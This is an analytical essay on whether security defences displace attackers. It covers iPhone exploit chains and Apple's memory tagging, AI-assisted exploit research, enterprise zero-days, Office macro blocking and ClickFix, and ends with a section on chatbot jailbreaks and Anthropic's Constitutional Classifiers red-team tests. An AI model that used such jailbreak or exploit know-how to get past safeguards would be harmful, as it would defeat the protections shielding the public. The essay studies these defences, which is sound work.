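Google's yearly counts of exploited flaws are a poor guide to chain length because they depend on both the number of attacks and the number of flaws in each chain. The mobile totals in the Android section were 17, 9 and 15 over three years. Three chains of three flaws would make nine and three chains of five would make fifteen, so the rebound in 2025 could have happened with no more attacks than before. Charrier and colleagues do say that several of that year's chains had three or more flaws.

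The counts probably miss part of each chain as well. Eleven of Coruna's 23 exploits, including all five pointer authentication bypasses, have no number in the public register of vulnerabilities, so a list of numbered flaws would make those chains look shorter than they are.

Some attackers instead used a single flaw and got less access to the phone. Between July 2024 and February 2025, somebody uploaded malicious photos to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, with file names suggesting that they had arrived over WhatsApp. The photos attacked a Samsung service that scans every image on the phone. One memory bug gave the attackers everything that service could reach, including all the victim's pictures and videos, without a sandbox escape or a kernel exploit. The image decoder had none of the checks on jumps that protect other parts of the phone. Google has not confirmed that this flaw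 was a zero-day, but two other flaws that were zero-days, one of them in Apple's image software, could be exploited under the same conditions.

Mitigations sometimes lead attackers to add stages to their exploit chains, and sometimes displace them to an easier but less valuable target.

### Did logic bugs replace memory corruption?

All six chains began with memory corruption. Apple said in its 2025 announcement that known spyware chains exploit memory safety flaws on iPhones, Windows and Android. Even if the six were a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to 39% of all chains working without memory corruption.

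These attacks are not a random sample, and the way researchers find them probably favours memory corruption. Beer worked partly from crash logs that failed attempts had left on victims' phones. Memory exploits tend to crash something when they fail, while a logic exploit as reliable as FORCEDENTRY's escape would seldom leave a crash log. Attackers know that crashes can expose them, and two of the spyware programs that DarkSword installs delete crash logs. Some stages are also missing from the evidence. BLASTPASS's sandbox escape was encrypted, so nobody can check whether it used logic bugs.

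When iPhone exploit chains include logic bugs, they appear in the later stages. FORCEDENTRY used memory corruption to get into the phone and logic bugs to move from one process to another. Similarly, attackers used a logic bug to escape the sandbox of Chrome for Windows in 2025. This pattern makes sense if image and font decoders are full of old, memory-unsafe code, while processes inside a phone exchange complicated objects that the receiving process may handle incorrectly.

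Attackers have used Apple's filter expressions to combine logic techniques with memory corruption. Apple restricted the expressions in 2021, but Triangulation and BLASTPASS both used them to run the attacker's program after exploiting a memory bug. These attacks still relied on memory corruption, but the expressions did some of the work of injected machine code, which code signing and pointer authentication had made difficult to use.

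The shift that Beer and Groß predicted has therefore not appeared in the published chains. But their prediction depended on memory tagging working as promised, and none of the six chains was built for the iPhones that have had it since 2025.

### What a chain costs

If defences force attackers to do more work, exploits should cost more. Zerodium, a company that bought exploits for resale, paid $1 million in November 2015 for a chain similar to Trident, according to Citizen Lab. In 2025 Apple wrote that spyware chains cost "millions of dollars". Taken at face value, these figures mean the price at least doubled in ten years, partly because of inflation.

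Apple's own rewards to researchers who report flaws have risen faster. The top reward was $200,000 when the programme began in 2016, $1 million from 2019 and $2 million from 2025, before bonuses. But rewards are an imperfect guide to how hard attacks are, because they reflect what Apple is prepared to pay. Zerodium had paid five times Apple's first maximum about nine months before Apple set it. Broker prices are also imperfect, since they rise with the number of government buyers as well as with the difficulty of the work. Apple also has an interest in describing attacks on its phones as expensive.

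High prices have not made exploit chains scarce for a company that can spread the cost over many customers. A Citizen Lab report quoted in Security Affairs' *PWNYOURHOME, FINDMYPWN, LATENTIMAGE* found that NSO used at least three zero-click chains in 2022 alone. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.

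An exploit chain also becomes cheaper as it ages. Google first saw parts of the Coruna exploit kit in February 2025, in the hands of a spyware vendor's customer. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on hacked Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Only a few months before the end of that year, Apple had written that the only system-level attacks it saw on iPhones came from spyware aimed at a very small number of people. The kit doesn't work on iOS versions released after December 2023, so the criminals needed victims whose phones were about two years out of date. Making current iPhones harder to attack does little for people who don't install updates.

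DarkSword also spread quickly. Google saw at least three separate groups use it in five months, and one of them had set it up incorrectly, so it sent every phone the exploit for iOS 18.7, whatever version the phone was running.

Coruna stops its attack if the phone is in Lockdown Mode. Its developers may have been unable to beat Lockdown Mode, or they may have judged that people who turn it on are the most likely to notice an attack and send it to a researcher, as Mansoor did. According to SecurityWeek, Citizen Lab also had not seen PwnYourHome, one of NSO's 2022 exploits, succeed against a phone in Lockdown Mode.

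## Memory tagging on Apple devices since 2025

The memory tagging that Beer and Groß's prediction depended on reached the iPhone in September 2025, with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Apple calls its version Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) and intends it to stop attackers from replacing one memory bug with another. If MIE works, attackers will have to find one of the rare memory bugs that are still useful, switch to another class of bug, or target people with older phones.

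### How the protection works

MIE builds on Apple's typed memory allocators, which keep objects of different types on separate pages of memory. iPhone pages are 16 kilobytes, so this works well for large objects. But small objects of similar types still share a page, and an attacker can overflow from one into the next.

Memory tags protect these small objects. The allocator gives each one a short secret number, and the address the program uses to reach the object carries the same number. The chip compares the two at every read or write, and the operating system can end the process if they differ. Apple's chips follow Arm's design, in which tags are four bits long and so have 16 possible values. An attacker who guesses blindly has about a 6% chance of passing one check and a 0.4% chance of passing two. A wrong guess crashes the process and leaves a record.

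Arm published the first version of this design in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple judged it too weak as a defence. In one mode the chip reported errors late, which gave an attacker a moment to act. The design also didn't check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Apple worked with Arm on a stronger version, which Arm released in 2022, and chose to stop every bad access immediately.

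Memory tags, like randomised addresses, only help while they stay secret. Apple therefore guards the stored tags even against an attacker who has compromised the kernel. It also designed the chip so that tags don't affect speculative execution, the guessing ahead that Spectre attacks exploit. On Google's Pixel phones tags did affect it, and researchers used the resulting timing differences to get past memory tagging. Apple could not entirely remove one variant of Spectre, but says an attacker would now typically need 25 or more suitable pieces of code for a better than 95% chance of success.

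Checking tags takes time, so Apple uses them only where the allocators can't protect memory on their own. Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) covers the kernel and more than 70 processes. Other developers can turn it on for their own apps.

### An overflow and a use-after-free

Suppose a program allocates 64 bytes for a visitor's name, and the allocator tags that buffer 5 and the next object 9. The visitor types 80 characters. The first 64 fit, but the 65th would land in memory tagged 9. The program's address carries tag 5, so the chip blocks the write and the process ends. The tag check stops the overflow at the first stray character, while a canary detects it only after it has happened.

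A use-after-free could occur in a messaging app that releases its record of an incoming call when the call ends but keeps a pointer to it, which carries tag 5. An attacker wants to put their own data in the released space. The typed allocator only lets objects of similar types go there, and gives the space a new tag, such as 12. When the app follows the old pointer, the tags don't match and the chip blocks the access. MiraclePtr deals with the same bug by delaying reuse of the memory, while MIE allows reuse but blocks access through the old pointer.

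MIE doesn't stop an overflow that stays inside one object. If a single object holds the name followed by a field recording whether the user is an administrator, both have the same tag. Writing a 65th character then changes the field without failing a check, which gives the attacker a data-only attack. Apple acknowledges that such bugs remain, but calls them extremely rare and expects even fewer to be good enough for a complete exploit. A few other effects of memory corruption also remained in its tests, though Apple found them too unreliable to build an exploit on. Apple didn't design MIE to stop logic bugs, such as those in FORCEDENTRY's sandbox escape.

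### Apple's test before release

Most evidence on displacement comes from watching offenders after a defence is in place, but Apple tried to find out beforehand what attackers could do instead. Its own team of attackers worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips.

The team took exploit chains from earlier attacks on Apple's devices and tried to make them work against MIE. Since those chains predated MIE and attackers would adapt, it also picked newer vulnerabilities that it thought had the best chance of surviving and listed every way of exploiting them. Apple says the team couldn't rebuild any of the chains, even by swapping in new bugs, and it published a chart showing where MIE stops six of them. MIE takes effect early in an attack, when the attacker has little control. Blocking one step usually breaks the rest of the chain, so the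 attacker has to start again with new bugs.

This is better evidence than a fall in bug counts, because the team knew how the defence worked and was looking for ways around it. But Apple ran the test itself and published the result without enough detail for outsiders to repeat it. The team also helped design MIE, and before release Apple closed the routes the team found, so the test is weak evidence about routes the team didn't think of. The test also covered only displacement from one memory bug to another, not to logic bugs or older phones.

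### The macOS exploit of May 2026

In May 2026 the security company Calif announced what it believed was the first public exploit to corrupt a Mac's kernel memory despite MIE, which Apple had brought to Macs with its M5 chip. The exploit worked on an M5 Mac running macOS 26.4.1. It is data-only and uses two vulnerabilities. Starting from an ordinary user account, it makes only normal system calls and gains root access, which allows almost complete control of the machine.

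Calif built the exploit with help from Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic. Bruce Dang of Calif found the bugs on April 25, and he and two colleagues, Dion Blazakis and Josh Maine, had a working exploit by May 1.

After Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6, Calif described them in *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*. One is a type confusion, and the other is an information leak in which the kernel returns memory it never initialized, which still contains old data. Leaks may be even more useful to attackers under MIE, because any addresses in the leaked memory can include their tags. Calif did not explain how it had combined the flaws to bypass MIE, saving that for a conference talk on August 5.

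Type confusion and data-only attacks were both familiar long before MIE, so nothing here is a new class of attack. Calif says Mythos Preview found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes. Only the route from those bugs to control of a machine with MIE is new, so the exploit is at most a new technique. It wasn't easy to find, since according to ironPeak, Apple also keeps the kernel's most sensitive data in memory that only one closely checked function can change.

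Calif's attacker also starts with an account on the Mac, which allows more freedom than an iPhone app has, so the exploit skips the remote break-in and sandbox escape that iPhone spyware usually needs. It therefore corresponds to the kernel stage of a chain such as Coruna. It shows that this stage is still possible under MIE, but doesn't test Apple's claim that MIE stops most attacks early in the chain.

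An Apple spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company takes reports of possible vulnerabilities very seriously, according to Cult of Mac.

### Later exploits on the iPhone

That autumn, Calif moved much closer to the spyware makers' starting point. On October 16, at a conference in Paris, it jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro, removing Apple's restrictions on what software can do. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that the attack got past MIE and could arrive through Signal or iMessage. Tamindir's *Kilit Modu Açık iPhone 18 Pro Jailbreak Edildi* adds that the jailbreak survived a restart, and that a week later Calif jailbroke another new model, the iPhone Duo, on the day it went on sale.

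Stefan Esser, a researcher at Calif, said that iOS 27.2, released on October 26, fixed most of the flaws used in Paris. The update fixed 163 flaws in all, and Apple said it knew of no attacks using any of them, according to iTnews.

Calif then showed a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reports that the jailbreak remained in place after an update to iOS 27.2. To start the attack, the phone's user had to accept a malicious PDF sent by AirDrop, Apple's short-range file sharing. Spyware that infects a phone without any action by its owner is harder to build. Calif released no technical details of this attack, so it can't yet be placed on the scale of novelty.

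### What AI does to the cost of searching

A mitigation like MIE leaves a small share of memory bugs usable. If that share is p, and finding and assessing each bug takes time t, an attacker needs t/p on average to get one that works. Suppose a new mitigation cuts the usable share from one bug in ten to one in a hundred. An attacker who can assess one bug a day now needs about 100 days instead of 10. If AI tools let the same attacker assess ten bugs a day, the search takes about 10 days again, as it did before the mitigation.

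Calif's record suggests that c has fallen. Between March and late July 2026, it reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple. *WeWorm* (2026) describes how Calif took over the messaging app WeChat on an iPhone 17e with a call that the victim didn't need to answer. Working with AI, Calif's team found the bug and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then spent another week turning it into a worm that spreads from phone to phone. The company says that a worm on this scale used to take a larger team months. The attack controlled only the app, not the whole phone, and the caller had to be on the victim's friend list.

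These claims come from a company that sells security services, and nobody has measured how long the same experts would have taken without AI. Calif's three researchers spent at most about 20 person-days on the macOS exploit, and Project Zero estimated three weeks for its exploit of a Pixel driver. The targets are too different to compare closely, but the similar figures suggest that AI helped Calif overcome a stronger defence with about the same amount of labour.

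AI seems to have reduced the work of getting past the mitigation less than the work of finding bugs. Calif says that human expertise mattered most at this stage. After Calif published the two flaws, a researcher set an AI agent to build an exploit from them, as *Calif MIE, Part I* describes. The agent used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. A log of the work, *Calif MIE exploitation challenge*, records 43 active hours and an estimated 8.8 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. The agent confirmed a way to write to kernel memory early on, then spent many hours trying to work out where things were. Both bugs were already known, so all of this effort went into exploiting them. However, an attacker might need to do most of this work only once if the technique also works with other bugs.

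Defenders can use the same AI tools to find bugs. iTnews reports that Apple credited AI companies with some of the fixes in iOS 27.2. Apple's July updates had fixed 187 flaws, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything (July 2026)* (2026). Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on who first finds the rare bugs that remain and on how quickly people install the updates.

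Calif found that once Mythos Preview had learned to attack one class of problem, it could handle nearly any problem in that class. Tools like this make it easier to keep searching a familiar class, which gives attackers less reason to invent a new one. AI could therefore both weaken a mitigation and reduce the pressure towards new kinds of attack, at least while the tools are better at known classes than at unknown ones.

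### Spyware since MIE

As of early November 2026, there seems to be no public report of spyware defeating MIE. By late September, Apple had confirmed two possible cases of attackers exploiting zero-days in 2026, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks on iOS*. Neither is known to involve a phone with MIE.

The first was a memory corruption flaw. According to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3*, attackers may have used it on versions before iOS 26. The iPhone 17 has never run anything older than iOS 26, so any such attacks must have been on other models.

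The second case is harder to interpret. Attackers may have used a flaw in Core Graphics, which draws images and PDFs, on versions of iOS before 27, according to Help Net Security's *Apple squashes zero-day bug exploited in “extremely sophisticated” attack (CVE-2026-86950)* (2026). The iPhone 17 runs some of these versions, but Apple did not say which models the attackers targeted. The flaw lets an attacker write outside a buffer, which tags should catch if the write reaches a neighbouring object. A public demonstration writes outside the buffer but does not achieve code execution, according to The Hacker News' *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges as WhatsApp PDF Checks Hint at Possible Delivery* (2026). If the malicious file arrived through a messaging app, the outcome might also depend on whether the app's developer had turned MIE on.

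Cybernews' *Apple patches zero-day exploit possibly used in “extremely sophisticated” attacks* reports that a Serbian civil society group has counted at least 14 people in the country targeted with Pegasus spyware since the start of 2026. The attackers used a zero-click exploit, but the article does not say which phone models they targeted.

MIE could increase researchers' bias towards finding memory exploits, because each wrong tag crashes a process. If attackers have made the shift that Beer and Groß predicted, that shift could stay hidden longer than a successful bypass of the tags.

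Attackers may also have had little need to beat MIE yet. MIE is only about a year old, and many of the people spyware customers want to watch still carry older phones. Like the English thieves who turned to cars without steering locks, spyware makers can concentrate on those phones until most of their targets have upgraded.

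## Enterprise appliances and Office macros: softer targets and older methods

Besides older iPhones, a blocked attacker can turn to softer targets in company networks, such as a firewall that accepts connections from anyone on the internet or an employee who opens an unexpected email attachment. Attackers have used both heavily in recent years, with methods long known to defenders. The evidence that a defence drove them there is much stronger for email attachments than for firewalls.

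### Zero-days in company equipment

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Of the 90, 43 (48%) were in enterprise technology, the products that organisations buy to run their networks and their business, up from 36 (46%) in 2024. Google calls this a structural shift, and both the number and the share were the highest it has recorded. But the rise from 36 to 43 could be chance, because two counts of that size typically differ by about seven even when nothing has changed.

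About half of the enterprise zero-days, 21, were in security and networking products. These include firewalls, which filter traffic between a company and the internet, and VPN devices, which let employees connect from home. Such devices have to accept connections from anyone on the internet, if only to show a login page, and the company's other machines trust them. Companies usually install software on laptops and servers that records suspicious behaviour, but most of these appliances lack it, so an intruder can stay unnoticed for a long time.

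This blind spot also affects the counts. Google knows of 14 zero-days in network edge devices and thinks the true number is higher. If attackers did move from closely monitored computers to appliances, the published totals would show only part of the move.

The flaws are often basic. Many come from failing to check a user's input or permissions, as in command injection. Another common flaw is unsafe deserialisation, where a program unpacks an object from an untrusted source and ends up running the attacker's commands. FORCEDENTRY's sandbox escape relied on the same weakness.

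These flaws give an attacker reliable control without the leaked memory address that a memory-corruption exploit against a server usually needs. They help explain why memory corruption made up only about 35% of the year's zero-days.

In late 2025 Google obtained an exploit chain for a SonicWall appliance that gives employees remote access. A weakness in how the appliance issued login tokens let the attackers pose as its administrator. They then ran commands using a forged object, which they made with a common public tool, and a missing check in an internal service gave them full control. Only the last flaw was a zero-day. SonicWall had fixed the first in January 2025 and the second in March 2024, although it didn't announce the second fix or give the flaw a public number. The chain has as many stages as Trident, but none of them corrupts memory and all of them use old classes of flaw.

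### Who attacked the appliances

If hardening phones and browsers had pushed attackers towards appliances, some of the groups that used to attack phones and browsers should now be attacking appliances. SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises* reports that Google could link 42 of the 90 zero-days to a type of attacker. Google linked 18 to spyware vendors, 15 to state espionage groups and nine to financially motivated criminals. Three of the spyware attributions and three of the espionage attributions are only likely.

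The hardening of phones affected spyware vendors most directly, but they kept attacking phones and browsers. State groups carried out much of the known hacking of appliances. Just over half of the zero-days linked to state groups, about eight, were in edge devices and security products. Criminals also favoured company software. From August 2025, for example, attackers exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite weeks before Oracle had a patch, and a group using the name of the CL0P extortion gang then emailed threats to executives at many companies.

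Attackers of these two kinds were more active in 2025 than in 2024, but they only returned to about their level of 2023:

| Zero-days linked to | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| Financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Anyone, including unknown attackers | 100 | 78 | 90 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the two groups' zero-days rose by nine, and the number in enterprise products rose by seven. If most of the nine were in enterprise products, these groups could explain nearly all of the enterprise increase without any attackers having moved away from phones. Zero-days in end-user products also rose, from 42 to 47, whereas a move away from those products should have lowered the number. However, if exploit chains got longer, each attack would use more zero-days, so the number of attacks on end-user products could have fallen even as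 the zero-day count rose.

Displacement remains possible, since Google could not attribute 48 of the zero-days. An espionage group that gave up browser exploits after 2021 or 2022, when they were most common, would not show up in a comparison that starts in 2023. Researchers would have to trace a group's targets over many years to find such a change. Hardening may also steer newcomers toward appliances, which take less work to attack than phones. That would raise the enterprise count even if no existing attacker changed methods.

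Some espionage groups appear to be putting more effort into targets that already suit them. Charrier and colleagues describe a campaign in which suspected Chinese operators stole intellectual property, possibly including source code, from technology companies. This could help them find new zero-days in those companies' products. Chinese groups also seem to share exploits more than they used to, so several of them may now use a flaw soon after it becomes public.

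### A soft spot inside a hardened phone

A softer target can also be one component of a well-defended device. The malicious WhatsApp photos described in the iPhone section exploited Quram, Samsung's library for reading images. Google's engineers have a rule of thumb, the Rule of 2, that code should have at most two of these three properties: it reads untrusted data, it is written in a memory-unsafe language, and it runs with high privileges. The Samsung service that scanned the photos had all three because it ran Quram, which is written in C++, inside its own privileged process.

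Android's memory manager did not apply its full hardening either, and it lacks a feature that delays the reuse of released memory. The image format let the attackers arrange memory predictably, which helped them get past address randomisation. Google found no other significant obstacle. WhatsApp doesn't automatically download pictures from unknown senders, so a victim probably had to tap the image first.

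Controlling that one service gave the attackers much of what a surveillance customer wants, but this doesn't prove that the phone's stronger defences drove them to Quram. Google calls the bug powerful and "quite shallow", and researchers have since found several more in the same component. A bug that easy to find would have been worth using on a poorly defended phone too.

### Blocking macros from the internet

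Microsoft's block on Office macros is a better test of displacement than phone and browser hardening because it was a single change, aimed at one method, on known dates. Phone and browser makers added their defences gradually, while the mix of attackers changed and investigators got better at recovering complete exploit chains. Any of these could change an annual total. If the macro block displaced attackers, macro use should fall around those dates, and the groups that relied on macros should switch to other methods. Another cause could produce the same pattern, but only if it began at the same time and affected the same method.

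A macro is a small program stored inside a document, usually to automate a task such as formatting a monthly report. Criminals emailed documents containing malicious macros, with a message that persuaded the recipient to turn them on. They didn't need a vulnerability, because Office is designed to run macros. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block XL4 macros, an old kind specific to Excel, and in February 2022 that it would block VBA macros, the more general kind, in files from the internet.

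Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive by download or email. Office used to open a labelled document with a warning and a button to enable its macros. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that the new warning has no such button. Users can still unblock a file, but they have to find the setting in the file's properties. Macros also still run if an approved publisher has signed them or the file is in a folder marked as trusted.

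### What attackers sent instead

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email security company Proofpoint, found that campaigns with macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. A campaign here is a set of attacks that Proofpoint's researchers analysed by hand. For VBA macros alone, Computer Weekly gives just under 70 campaigns in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022.

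Over the same period, campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Windows put the Mark of the Web on a container, such as a disk image or a RAR archive, but not on the document inside, so the block did not apply to the document. Campaigns using shortcuts, which are small files that open a program when clicked, rose by 1,675%, but from almost nothing. The smallest whole numbers that fit that percentage exactly are 4 campaigns rising to 71.

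The number of these campaigns grew, not only their share, so this is not a composition effect. Proofpoint also tracked individual groups, which Google's annual totals do not allow. Of the 15 groups it saw using disk images, more than half started doing so after January 2022, and at least ten groups took up shortcuts from February. The group that spread the Emotet malware usually sent Word or Excel files with macros, but after April it also tried Excel add-ins and zipped shortcuts. This is displacement in the strict sense, because known offenders changed method to keep offending.

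Macro campaigns had fallen by two thirds before the VBA block reached most Office users. Only people using preview versions got it in April 2022, and most got it from July 27, after Proofpoint's count had ended. Criminals may have acted on the announcement, since new methods take time to build. Some may have reacted to the XL4 change, which was already in force by February according to *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage dwindles?*, an article by Wixey at the security company Sophos. A single large group can also distort such counts. XL4 campaigns jumped in March 2022, probably because Emotet's operators were busier, and Emotet's activity dropped in April.

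Later figures make the block a more convincing cause. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports nearly 700 campaigns using VBA macros in 2021 and almost as many using XL4 macros. Campaigns using either type fell by nearly two thirds in 2022 and had almost disappeared in the first months of 2023. One group's habits could explain a dip, but they are unlikely to explain the near-disappearance of a method that criminals of every size had used.

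No single method replaced macros. Proofpoint describes criminals testing one file type after another, many of them old, and copying whatever seemed to work for others. Since the company counted attempts and not infections, its figures can't show whether people opened disk images and shortcuts as readily as they had enabled macros. If people opened them less readily, the block protected people even though the attacks continued.

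### The OneNote wave

One file type criminals tried was the notebook format of OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Proofpoint saw six campaigns that used it in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023. The notebook showed a picture of a button with a file hidden behind it. A recipient who double-clicked the picture and dismissed a warning ran the attacker's program. The December campaigns all delivered the same malware, but by the end of January there were eight kinds. Several antivirus products missed the early samples. Proofpoint linked the wave to the macro block, because criminals had been trying rarely used file types since the block began.

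Microsoft responded by quietly fixing a gap that had let OneNote attachments avoid the Mark of the Web, as SecurityWeek reported. It then stopped people from opening risky embedded files directly from a notebook, according to Microsoft's *OneNote blocks embedded files that have dangerous extensions*. The table lists Microsoft's changes alongside Proofpoint's observations.

| Date | Microsoft's change | Attackers' methods |
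|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Announces XL4 block | Just under 70 VBA campaigns that month |
| February 2022 | Announces VBA block | Groups begin to adopt shortcuts |
| April 2022 | VBA block reaches preview users | Emotet group starts to try other file types |
| June 2022 | | Just over 21 VBA campaigns that month |
| July 2022 | Main rollout of VBA block | |
| January 2023 | VBA block reaches the slowest update channel | Over 50 OneNote campaigns |
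| May 2023 | Rollout of OneNote block begins | |
| January 2024 | OneNote block reaches the slowest channel | |

Microsoft began the OneNote block about three months after the January surge, and the block reached the slowest-updating companies eight months after that. Criminals who could switch file types within weeks had plenty of time to use each one before Microsoft blocked it.

### ClickFix

ClickFix, a trick that has since spread widely, doesn't need a malicious attachment. A web page shows a fake error, or a fake test that the visitor is human, and tells the visitor to copy a command and run it. The victim does by hand what a macro used to do automatically, so there is no document for Office to check. Proofpoint was the first to spot it, in March 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Attacks Surge 517% in 2025*.

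The security company ESET found in its report for the first half of 2025 that ClickFix had grown by more than 500%. It made up nearly 8% of all the attacks ESET blocked, second only to phishing. ESET (2026) reports that detections rose another 108% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, though some of this growth may come from ESET's products getting better at recognising the trick. One newer version gets into a victim's cloud account without stealing a password, by abusing the system people use to give apps access.

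The macro block probably helped ClickFix by removing an easier option, but the evidence is weaker than for shortcuts. About twenty months passed between the main rollout and the first sighting, and nobody seems to have published a count of the individual groups that switched from macros to ClickFix. ClickFix is also cheap, and criminals sell kits for making the fake pages, so it would have attracted criminals even if macros still worked. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) identifies five separate clusters of activity using the same basic lure.

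ClickFix is a new technique, but attackers have long persuaded people to run harmful programs themselves. This approach and related ones still account for most attempts to get into a system, with harmful actions by users, valid accounts, social engineering and phishing together making up 73.3% in Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report*, according to InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026).

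Phishing was the way in for 23% of the break-ins that Microsoft's incident responders investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). The share that began with attacks on internet-facing applications rose from 15% to 24%. Google's responders, by contrast, still see exploits much more often than phishing, perhaps because they work for different customers.

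The jump in phishing may partly reflect how responders label cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* reports that social engineering, a separate category, fell from 15% to 7% over the same period, so the two together rose from 22% to 30%. Microsoft thinks AI is helping attackers write convincing messages and find flaws, but says of the uses it has seen that "none of these represent new attack methods".

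### A takedown in 2026

In early March 2026, Microsoft disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out ready-made phishing tools. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) puts Tycoon2FA's volume at 1.2 million messages in June, 92% below its monthly average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025. No other service had replaced it at a similar scale by then. Phishing pages hidden behind a test for human visitors, a method Tycoon2FA had dominated, fell by 81% from their March peak.

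The 92% figure overstates the takedown's effect. Microsoft's monthly percentages imply that the service sent about 8.7 million messages in February, so its volume had already fallen by more than 40% before the takedown. The steepest drop came in May, two months after the takedown. Measured from February, the decline is still large, at about 86%, but three months is a short time for customers to find or build a substitute.

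Some of them may have switched to voice calls. Malicious calls through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, rose by 31% from April to May and by another 27% in June, just as Tycoon2FA's volume collapsed. By the end of June they were nearly ten times as frequent as in mid-2025. But Microsoft says they had risen by only about 80% since the start of 2026, so they were already at more than five times the mid-2025 level in January, before the takedown. The takedown could have added to the rise in May and June, but the calls were already increasing before it. Microsoft has not identified any of the callers as former Tycoon2FA customers.

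## Chatbot safeguards against misuse

Email criminals who lost macros could try other file types. Similarly, people whose requests for a chatbot's help with a weapon or a break-in fail can reword them, look for a gap in the safeguards, or try another model. Developers have strengthened those safeguards a good deal since 2024, and outside evaluators have timed how long experts need to get past them. Most of these findings come from people paid to attack the models, so they are better evidence of how strong the safeguards are than of how misusers behave.

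A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden requests in a subject, such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers fear universal jailbreaks most. Someone without training who wants to carry out a long technical process needs many detailed answers and can't tell wrong ones from right ones, so a jailbreak that works on one question in five is of little use. A universal jailbreak resembles the ability to read and write any memory address, which exploit writers build from a memory bug, because the rest of the attack can depend on it.

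### The layers a misuser meets

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself on forbidden requests until it declines them. This is weak protection on its own. When Sharma and colleagues ran a large set of jailbreak attempts against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refusal training stopped 14% of them. The test was harsh because the researchers had already discarded any attempt that failed against a model without refusal training.

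Classifiers are separate models that check the user's messages, the chatbot's answers or both, and block what looks forbidden. Even if a jailbreak gets the chatbot to answer, a classifier can stop the answer from reaching the user.

Account monitoring looks for signs of misuse across many conversations. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, developers try to detect and ban malicious users, and some pay people who report jailbreaks so that they can defend against the ones in circulation. A company that runs its model on its own computers can fix a jailbreak for every user at once. Users can't stay on an old version unless the company keeps offering it, whereas iPhone owners who don't install updates remain exposed to kits such as Coruna.

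Published tests provide little evidence about account monitoring, because testers are allowed to make failed attempts. Sharma and colleagues counted testers as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. An ordinary customer with that record might lose their account.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, disguised some with known jailbreaks, mixed in harmless text, and trained two classifiers on the result. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new training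 data.

The input classifier reads the user's message, and the output classifier reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Later in training, the researchers scored each position by the highest estimate up to that point, because in real use an answer can't resume once the classifier has stopped it.

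To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants partly for their experience and ethical judgment. About 183 took an active part. They tried to get the chatbot to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An automatic grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and accepted answers that scored at least half as well.

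The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) and sent in 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions at the half-detail standard, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to suggest what that means for a long process. If each step needs one detailed answer, and a misuser has a 60% chance of getting it, the chance of getting every answer is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. The testers' results suggest that difficulty varies, since four reports answered the hardest question and more than thirty answered the easiest. A misuser could also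 get partial answers from the chatbot and fill some of the gaps from other sources.

The prototype worked, but it was impractical to deploy because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A second version, built from smaller models and aimed at chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and raised the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But people had spent their thousands of hours attacking the stricter prototype, so those attacks can't show how well the second version would withstand human attackers.

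### What remained once known jailbreaks failed

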